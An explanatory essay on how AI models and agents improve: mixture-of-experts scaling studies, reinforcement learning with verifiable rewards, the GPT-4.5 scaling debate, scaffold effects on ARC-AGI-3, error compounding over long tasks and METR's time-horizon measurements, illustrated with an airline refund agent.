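Tian and colleagues, at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters to measure "efficiency leverage", their term for a mixture's compute-equivalent gain over a dense model. They kept the computation per token constant and increased the number of experts from 2 to 256. At every budget, the model that used the smallest share of its experts, 0.8%, had the lowest loss.

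They also found that the saving grows with the compute budget. For a mixture that uses 3.1% of its experts, all of the best size, their fitted formula gives a saving of about 4.6 times at 10²⁰ operations and 7.2 times at 10²². Both are well above the constant factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

To test the prediction, the team trained two models on the same trillion tokens: a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters and a mixture, Ling-mini-beta, with 17.5 billion. The mixture used only 0.85 billion parameters for each token, so it needed about a seventh of the compute. It learned more slowly at first, but by the end the two models' losses differed by only about 0.01. The mixture averaged 45.5 on a large set of benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for the dense model.

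The estimated saving of 4.6 at 10²⁰ operations is far below the Warsaw team's 20. Tian and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. They tuned the training settings for each budget, while the earlier study used the same settings throughout, and the earlier mixtures used a smaller share of their experts. They also found that making the experts smaller lowered the loss at first but then raised it, even ignoring the computation needed for routing.

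*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier formulas, and none covers all five of these factors: total parameters, active parameters, amount of text, expert size and the share of experts that every token uses. Any of these formulas could mislead about a factor that its researchers held constant, as Clark's did about text. The savings from mixtures of experts also count only arithmetic. Ling-mini-beta needs almost three times as much memory as the dense model it matches, and spreading experts over many chips means the chips must exchange more data.

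Still, three of the four main studies contradict the idea that mixtures stop paying off in large models, and the fourth made its prediction under a restriction that no laboratory has to accept. If mixtures were only a last resort for models that had become too large, developers would also have no reason to build small ones. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, suggest otherwise:

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share used for one token |
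|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | 16 billion | 2.8 billion | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% |
| Ling-mini-beta (research model) | 2025 | 17.5 billion | 0.85 billion | 4.9% |

DeepSeekMoE and Ling-mini-beta are less than a tenth of the size at which Hotz thought dense models stopped being practical. DeepSeek could easily have trained a dense model with 7 billion parameters instead of DeepSeekMoE, but according to Tian and colleagues, DeepSeekMoE performs about as well as a dense model of that size while using 2.8 billion parameters for each token. If the leaked figures for GPT-4 are right, it used about 15% of its parameters for each token.

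### Memory and reasoning

A model could reach a lower loss by knowing more facts or by reasoning better, and the difference would matter to an airline using it as a customer service agent. The agent can look up a fare rule in a database, but it has to work out for itself how the rule applies to a customer who changed one leg of a journey and missed the other.

In *Mixture of Parrots* (2024), Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues added experts while keeping the number of active parameters fixed. The models got steadily better at memorizing, but their reasoning stopped improving. The paper also gives a theoretical argument about *width*, roughly the number of values each expert works with. It proves that a mixture whose experts are too narrow cannot solve some problems about graphs (networks of points and connections), no matter how many experts it has. A dense model that is only slightly wider can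 solve these problems.

An airline's route map is a graph. To work out whether a passenger can get from Oslo to Lima with one change, a model has to combine the routes out of Oslo with the routes into Lima. Extra experts give the model more places to store routes, but only a few experts process each token, and each is as narrow as before, so the model has no more room to combine what it has stored. Extra experts do help with memorizing, because the router can send questions about different facts to different experts, and each expert has to hold only some of the facts.

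The theorem shows that adding experts is no substitute for width. Developers can also make the experts wider, so it does not show that mixtures of experts can't reason. The theorem applies to particular problems, and experiments have to show how much it matters for ordinary tasks. The team trained a series of mixtures and dense models and tested them on common benchmarks. *Mixture of Parrots* reports that more experts helped with questions that depend on knowledge but brought no similar benefit in reasoning.

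That result depends partly on which models one compares. Abnar and colleagues note that the mixtures fell behind dense models with the same *total* number of parameters. Such a dense model does far more computation for each token, so it should be better at some tasks. A developer with a fixed budget would want to know whether the mixture beats a dense model that costs the same.

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained families of mixtures on fixed compute budgets, varying the total parameters, the active parameters and the number of experts the router picks. Among models with the same loss, those that did more computation per token reasoned better. Scores on memory tests rose with total parameters. Reasoning was best at a particular ratio of training tokens to total parameters, so a developer could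 harm it by adding experts without adding training text. They report that reinforcement learning after the initial training did not change these patterns.

According to the leaked figures, GPT-4 was trained on 46 tokens per active parameter, comfortably above the rule of 20, but only about 7 per parameter when all parameters are counted. Nakamura's finding suggests that the ratio of tokens to total parameters matters for reasoning too, though nobody has established the best ratio for a model of that size.

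Tian's two models have nearly the same loss but differ sevenfold in computation per token, so they allow another check. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the dense model scored 48.0 and the mixture 35.7, as one would expect from Nakamura's results. But the mixture did better on competition mathematics problems (29.8 against 23.7) and on a test of multi-step logic (61.3 against 55.6). So a mixture doesn't reason worse at everything, and an average across tests can hide a loss as large as the 12 points on BBH.

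Abnar and colleagues found that among models with the same loss, the sparser ones did worse on reading comprehension, in which a model answers questions about a passage. On tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, such models scored about the same, however sparse they were. The reading weakness is closer to the airline's work, because an agent does something very similar when it applies the fare rules in its prompt to a request. The researchers suspect that the sparser models do too little computation while reading, but they did not confirm this. When models wrote out their reasoning first, mixtures improved more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. An airline could therefore recover some of the difference by having the agent reason for longer, but this would use up part of the saving.

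### Unstable routers in reinforcement learning

Mixtures of experts also complicate the training of agents. In reinforcement learning, developers usually run one fast program to generate the agent's attempts and another to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The two programs round numbers slightly differently, and a router can magnify the difference by sending the same token to different experts in each. Each adjustment can also change which experts the router picks for text the model has already generated.

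Common training algorithms are sensitive to this because they compare each token's probability under the current model with its probability when the agent wrote it. Suppose the agent wrote "approve" with a probability of 90%, but the second program computes 10% because it sends the token to a different expert. The ratio is 0.11, even if the model has learned nothing since. The algorithm treats the difference as a real change in the model and corrects for it. Enough of these false corrections can make training unstable or ruin it.

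In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team proposed a remedy called GSPO (group sequence policy optimization). It compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens:

ratio = (probability of the answer now / probability of the answer when written)^(1/length).

If "approve" is one token in a 1,000-token answer and the probabilities of the other tokens have not changed, the ratio is (0.1/0.9)^(1/1000) = 0.998. One token that went to the wrong expert therefore has almost no effect on the training step.

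Other researchers dealt with the routers directly in the same year. Their software records which experts the fast program used for each token and makes the second program use the same ones. This removes the mismatch in routing but requires storing the choices. A model like DeepSeek-V3 makes 464 choices per token, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces 464,000.

Both methods make mixtures more practical for training agents. Dense models have no router, so they need neither method. The need for these methods is a drawback of mixtures that the compute comparisons above don't include.

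### How much of the argument survives

Hotz was right that dense models had become expensive to run and that longer training was improving them less than before. He was also right to play down the trillion parameters. GPT-4 had about 1.6 times as many active parameters as GPT-3, so his phrase "a little bigger" is fair. The work on reasoning suggests that, for many tasks, comparing active parameters is more informative than comparing totals.

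His conclusion doesn't follow from these points. A mixture of experts reaches the same loss as a dense model with several times less compute, and in most of the experiments that advantage stays constant or grows as the compute budget increases. So a laboratory with many other ideas would still have had good reason to use one. With this design, OpenAI could also keep scaling in the ordinary way, by increasing the active parameters and the amount of training text.

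Adding experts and changing nothing else, which is scaling in its narrowest sense, seems to improve a model's knowledge more than its ability to apply a rule. The results are therefore less encouraging for anyone who hopes to improve reasoning this way.

None of these studies measured the reliability of agents directly. They report loss and scores on questions with a single answer. None tested an agent on the same refund request five times, so an airline can't use them to judge whether a mixture would make fewer mistakes than a dense model with the same loss.

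## What has improved agents since GPT-4?

Agents can do much more than they could when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Since then, developers have enlarged some models and shrunk others, improved the training text, added reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and rewritten the scaffolds. They usually changed several of these at once, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. The cases that come closest to isolating the effect of model size date from 2025.

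### GPT-4.5

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest chat model up to then. Fortune (2025) reported outside estimates of as many as 4 or 5 trillion parameters, more than twice the leaked figure for GPT-4. The model answered without reasoning first, and OpenAI presented it as the result of scaling up the initial training on text. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time, and with o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length:

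| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high reasoning setting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| Questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |

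GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, and it answered 62.5% of short factual questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. But the small reasoning model was far better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics and at fixing software faults. GPT-4.5 did better on the freelance programming jobs, so the advantage of reasoning did not extend to all programming.

OpenAI says that for GPT-4.5 it scaled up compute and data and also improved the architecture and the training algorithm. The model is therefore a fair example of scaling parameters and text together, with some new methods, but it doesn't show the effect of adding parameters alone.

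GPT-4.5 was also expensive. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) lists its price as $75 per million tokens read and $150 per million written, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. If an airline's agent reads 20,000 tokens and writes 2,000 to process one refund, GPT-4.5 costs $1.80 and GPT-4o costs 7 cents. Training GPT-4.5 also required several clusters of chips because no single cluster had enough computing power, according to OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, quoted in *GPT 4.5* (Lockwood).

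### Had size stopped paying?

Many people took GPT-4.5 as proof that it had. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". GPT-5, released in August 2025, would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of initial training to continue the trend of earlier GPT models, some 45 times the leaked estimate for GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used fewer operations than it had for GPT-4.5.

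Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is a second case. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that Meta trained it with more than three times GPT-4's compute, yet it did not clearly beat the best models from competing laboratories on benchmarks. This shows that a large training run doesn't guarantee a leading model, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because those models also differed from Behemoth in data and methods.

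Defenders of scaling reply that GPT-4.5 improved about as much as anyone should have expected. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months and changed its methods little in that time, so the differences between the models are mostly due to scale. tmychow drew a trend through their benchmark scores and extended it by the tenfold increase in compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which scored on or above the trend.

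The refitted Chinchilla formula also suggests that a modest improvement was to be expected from a tenfold increase in compute. Starting from the leaked figures for GPT-4 (280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens), it predicts that a tenfold increase, divided evenly between parameters and text, lowers the loss by only 0.028. The formula predicts about the same difference between Gopher and Chinchilla, which were 7.6 points apart on MMLU. It describes dense models, so the 0.028 figure is only a rough guide.

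A weakness of this reply is that OpenAI had two years between the models to improve its methods and data, so GPT-4.5 should have done better than a trend based on compute alone. If it only matched the trend, either the new methods added little or the extra compute added less than the trend implies. Still, the two sides disagree more about what counts as a failure than about the facts. Models kept improving as they got larger, but the gains had become expensive, and OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve models.

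Epoch AI explains GPT-5 this way. Until about September 2024, laboratories typically used 100 times as much compute for initial training as for everything after it. Then researchers found ways to use much more compute in the later stage, mainly through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a laboratory cut the compute for initial training about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, initial training that would have cost $200 million now costs $20 million, while later training still costs $2 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

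Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Reinforcement learning takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and someone has to design the tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI probably chose a smaller model and trained it as far as its tasks and experiments allowed.

### How reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works

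The method that changed the economics is known as *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. It needs tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or the simulated refunds described earlier. A common version, called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), repeats the following steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task, writing out its reasoning each time.
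2. A program checks each result and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more likely and those in worse-than-average attempts less likely. A limit on each adjustment keeps the model from changing too abruptly.
5. The updated model moves on to other tasks.

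The comparison in step 3 produces a number called the *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose the airline's model handles the same refund eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Training therefore needs tasks that the model gets right only some of the time.

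Nobody has to write an example answer for this. But the reward depends only on the result, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning.

### New abilities or more dependable ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they compared models from several families before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and allowed hundreds of attempts per problem, sometimes more than a thousand.

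The trained models solved more problems than the original models with a single attempt, but fewer with many attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, a model's success rate on single attempts at its training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it could solve in 256 attempts kept falling.

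To see how both can happen, suppose a model solves each of ten refund problems on 10% of attempts before training. After training, it solves each of eight on 60% of attempts and never solves the other two.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 10% | 48% |
| pass@100 | 99.997% | 80% |
| pass^5 (all five attempts succeed) | 0.001% | 6.2% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but also makes it lose some of them. This disappointed them because reinforcement learning had produced new strategies in games such as Go. For an airline, the result is mostly good news. It can't discard failed attempts, so only the first and third rows of the table matter. On Minerva, training increased both the number of problems that a model solved almost every time and the number it never solved. More consistent failures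 make an agent easier to deploy. However, the experiments covered single questions and did not measure pass^k for an agent that uses tools.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that pass@k rewards guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if the reasoning was also correct, as judged by a second language model. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024, except on the Minerva benchmark.

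They also explained why rewarding right answers can improve reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 30% of its attempts, and that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 20% of the time. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.41. Sound attempts earn more than that on average and faulty ones less, so training makes sound reasoning more common, even though it also rewards one faulty attempt in five.

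Guessing can't explain everything that Yue and colleagues found. They read the original model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. But they checked few problems by hand, so some of the original models' lead in the hardest mathematics may still be due to lucky guesses.

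Later work mostly finds that whether reinforcement learning adds abilities depends on the task. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested this in experiments that controlled what the model had learned before reinforcement learning. The model gained abilities only if its initial training had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were at the edge of what it could do. Initial training covers the tasks in standard mathematics and programming tests more extensively, which would explain the results of Yue and colleagues.

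*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on problems the original model rarely solves. If the correct approach appears in 1% of attempts, 85% of groups of 16 attempts won't include it. Training can therefore settle on a wrong approach before the correct one has earned a reward.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, observed both outcomes in one model. After training on 48,000 mathematics problems, Qwen3-14B usually solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, its success rate rose both on the first attempt, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and within 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%. When Cheng and colleagues sorted the solutions by method, they found that the trained model used fewer methods per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used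 a method that did not appear in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those methods may not have been new to the model, because a method it originally used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) is the work closest to the airline's case. It varies the number of attempts and the number of times an agent may interact with its tools. On tasks that require combining several tool calls, reinforcement learning did enlarge the set of tasks that agents could do. The improvement came more from reasoning about the results than from looking things up. An airline agent has to combine steps like this when it checks a booking, finds a cancelled flight and then needs a different fare rule. Text written by people contains few complete examples of such work.

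*Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews evidence that reinforcement learning combines and strengthens basic skills that earlier training has to supply. In one study it cites, reinforcement learning had stopped improving a model, but began to improve it again after the model's developers trained it on text rich in particular reasoning habits.

### How far does reinforcement learning scale?

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a counterpart to the scaling laws for initial training. They used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, mostly to train a dense model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Success on similar problems that they had kept out of training followed an S-shaped curve:

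R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after using an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the rate approaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the team's best recipe, B was about 2, so the model has made 90% of its possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times.

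The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and correctly forecast the next 50,000. But the ceiling is specific to one model, one set of problems and one recipe. With everything else fixed, the gains from more reinforcement learning level off, just as the gains from more parameters do when the training text is fixed.

Developers can raise the ceiling, sometimes at very little cost. In one early version of the recipe, doing the model's final calculation with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model reason for up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling. Some recipes that looked better in short runs ended up worse in long ones, so a laboratory that only bought more chips for a poor recipe would have wasted much of the money.

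A larger model also raised the ceiling on performance. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters, was trained with the same recipe and surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The comparison leaves out the compute used for initial training, and the two models differed in more than size. Still, it suggests that size and reinforcement learning work better together than either does alone.

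In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made a more pessimistic estimate by comparing charts OpenAI had published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. Raising the score on AIME problems from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times as much reasoning per answer, or roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ten times the reinforcement learning therefore raised scores about as much as three times the reasoning. Ord also argued that most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from teaching models to use longer reasoning well, and customers pay for that longer reasoning with every request.

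Ord argued that scaling up reinforcement learning had seemed to need little extra compute because laboratories started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as initial training, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%. Once it uses as much as initial training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. He estimated that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times as much reinforcement learning, compared with 100 times as much initial training.

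That conflicts with Epoch AI's judgment that tripling later training had been at least as useful as tripling initial training. By Ord's figures, reinforcement learning would have to increase 27-fold to match a tripling of initial training. Part of the difference may be that Epoch AI was describing the first reasoning models, when the easiest gains were still available, while Ord was extending a trend over many tenfold increases. Neither estimate is precise, because the original o1 charts had no numbers on their compute axes and Ord combined his reading of them with separate rough estimates of what extra reasoning is worth.

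Khatri's curve is also much steeper than Ord's trend. With B at 2, moving from a fifth to four-fifths of the possible gain takes only four times the compute. But the curve tracks progress within one training run on familiar kinds of problem, towards a ceiling of 61%, whereas Ord compared different models on a public test over a much wider range of scores. Cheng and colleagues showed mathematically that an S-curve and a straight line can both fit part of the same process. They also showed that how well such curves predict later results depends on the training problems and the test. Khatri and colleagues left agents that work over many steps for future work, and nobody has yet published a comparable law for them.

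### One model with two scaffolds

Developers can also improve an agent without training the model, by changing its scaffold. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The agent has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and win in few moves. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

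The two scaffolds differ in how much of the model's earlier work they retain. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game, but the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

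| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
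| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. With maximum reasoning in both cases, the better memory added 36 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

On the games that both versions solved, the version with the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. Without the adapter, the model probably used much of its reasoning to rediscover what it had already worked out. An airline's agent could have the same problem. If it establishes early in a conversation that the airline cancelled the flight, and the scaffold then discards that reasoning, the agent may later apply the ordinary fare rule and refuse the refund.

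Extra reasoning mattered much more when memory was poor. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 17.5% on the low setting to 62.7% on the maximum, although the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. The total cost was lower on the maximum setting than on the low one, perhaps because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves. In the adapter, the reasoning setting made almost no difference.

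The scaffold explains only part of Astra's success. TNW warns against a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, because only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, Astra still leads by 55 points, and this gap must come from the models or their reasoning settings. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work, and does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

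### The case for size, and why outsiders can't settle it

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research and major investment in pre-training (the initial training on text), reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend). This gives some support to the view that larger-scale pre-training still matters, but investing in pre-training can mean improving the text, training for longer or enlarging the model.

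Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that OpenAI would return to larger training runs. It cited an estimate that laboratories could increase the compute used for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that started at 1% of the compute used for initial training would match it within eight months. After that, further growth would require a larger total budget, and the reason for preferring smaller runs would disappear.

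Large models can also improve small ones. Yue and colleagues found that *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, extended what the small model could solve, unlike the reinforcement learning they tested. Part of a small agent's skill may therefore come from a much larger model that is never released to customers. Epoch AI notes that this also complicates measuring training compute, because it isn't clear whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote some of its training text.

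Outsiders can't calculate these contributions without knowing what changed. Suppose a developer doubles a model's parameters, improves its training text, uses ten times more reinforcement learning and gives it a new scaffold, and its success rate on refunds rises from 60% to 80%. Properly dividing the 20-point gain among these four changes would take up to 16 versions of the agent, one for each combination of old and new parts. The effects may not be additive, since better memory can make extra reasoning almost useless, as it did for Astra.

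When a developer keeps a model's parameter count secret, outsiders can't take the first step of comparing models of known size. Price is a poor substitute for the count because it also reflects profit margins and server efficiency. GPT-4.5's high price is consistent with a very large model, but outsiders can't use it to tell 4 trillion parameters from 5 trillion, or total parameters from active ones. Published scaling experiments avoid this problem, but their models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

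### Back to the three readings

Commercial models released since GPT-4 provide no clean test of *more parameters only*, because OpenAI changed the data and methods of GPT-4.5 along with its size. GPT-4.5 is evidence that *more parameters and more text* brings real gains, especially in knowledge, but its price made it impractical for most agents. A smaller model with more reinforcement learning then beat it on many agent tasks.

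*Compute of every kind* fits the record best, since reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both use large amounts of computation. Even so, "alone" is hard to defend, because Khatri and colleagues found that the training recipe determines the best performance a model can reach, and somebody has to build tasks whose results a program can check. A program can easily check whether an airline's agent refunded the right amount, but it is harder to write one that checks whether the agent treated an upset customer fairly.

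The change of scaffold falls outside all three readings. It left Astra's parameters untouched and raised its score while reducing the computation it used.

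## Why do small error rates matter so much on long tasks?

An agent can be right at almost every step and still fail most long tasks, because one uncorrected mistake may spoil the result. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, although the simplest calculation of their success rate assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail. Researchers disagree about what the pattern of agents' failures on long tasks means.

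### One mistake in a hundred steps

Suppose a task has n steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the first two right with probability p × p. If it never repairs an error, it completes the whole task with probability

p^n.

This is the arithmetic that janus applied to tokens. Over 100 steps, 99% accuracy on each step gives a 37% chance of success, and 99.9% gives a 90% chance. For a refund that takes the airline's agent 20 steps, the chances are 82% and 98%.

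The formula also gives the length of task that an agent can manage. Writing e for the error rate, 1 − p, it succeeds half the time on tasks of

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p) ≈ 0.69 / e

steps. That is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 steps at 0.1%. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the achievable task about ten times longer, whatever success rate the user requires. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would raise the score by only 0.9 percentage points. Small gains in accuracy can therefore matter greatly, as janus argued. The standard is also severe, since completing 100 steps 99% of the time takes an error rate of one in ten thousand.

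### LeCun's argument and the reply

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has used this formula to argue that language models are a dead end. They write one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. According to PPC Land, a slide from one of his talks defines e as the probability that a token leaves the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, "assuming independence of errors". Training can make e smaller, but a long enough answer will still almost certainly go wrong.

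*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on a Stanford website, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun conceded that independence is a strong assumption, and Fridman asked whether training might pull a model back towards the truth after a mistake (recounted in Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*).

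Models can correct their mistakes at least some of the time. A model that calculates the wrong fare may check its reasoning and correct the fare before it answers. Khatri and colleagues found that a model allowed 32,000 tokens of reasoning eventually did better than one allowed 14,000. If errors only accumulated, the longer reasoning would have made answers worse. Agents also get feedback from their tools. If the airline's agent mistypes a booking reference, the database reports that no such booking exists, and the agent can try again.

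Repairing errors matters as much as avoiding them. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of those errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it completes a 100-step task 90% of the time instead of 37%. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that asking a model to reconsider can also spoil correct answers. If the same agent wrongly changed 0.2% of its correct steps, its success rate would fall to 74%.

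Errors may also cause further errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which earlier mistakes raised the error rate on later steps in models that didn't reason before answering. When Qwen3 did reason first, its accuracy stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn. LeCun's formula can be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic for models whose mistakes lead to more mistakes, so it can't replace measuring how often agents fail on tasks of different lengths.

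### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, which measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR determines the length of most tasks by paying skilled professionals to attempt them and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it relies on experts' estimates or on times from its own quality checks. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and range from one second to more than 20 hours. An agent attempts each task several times.

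METR then fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives a formula that is equivalent to

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs for the task. The *50% time horizon* is h, because the formula gives 50% when t equals h. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the agent's actual successes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large group of similar ones. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve:

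80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, and METR's published adjustments imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two horizons correspond to a β of about 0.6, at which the curve predicts 93% success on tasks that take a person ten minutes. A twelve-hour horizon means that the agent fails about half the time on tasks that take a person twelve hours. It doesn't mean that the agent can work unsupervised for twelve hours, since it usually works much faster than a person.

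Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attributed the increase mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, reasoning logically and using tools. METR (2026) used a larger suite of tasks and measured a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Some of that progress evidently comes from recovering from mistakes, which LeCun's formula leaves out.

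### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for METR's data. Its central quantity is the *hazard rate*, the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of a task if it has not failed already. (The minutes are those a person would need.) Ord assumed that this rate is constant, as it is for a radioactive atom. Success then falls by half with every additional h minutes:

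success rate = 0.5^(t/h).

This has the same form as p^n, with minutes in place of steps. It fits the idea that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, all of which must succeed. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The model also predicts that every agent's 80% horizon will be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times its 50% horizon, which is easy to check.

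| Model and estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon from METR's curve | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, corrected in 2026 | 55 min | 18 min | 20 min | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
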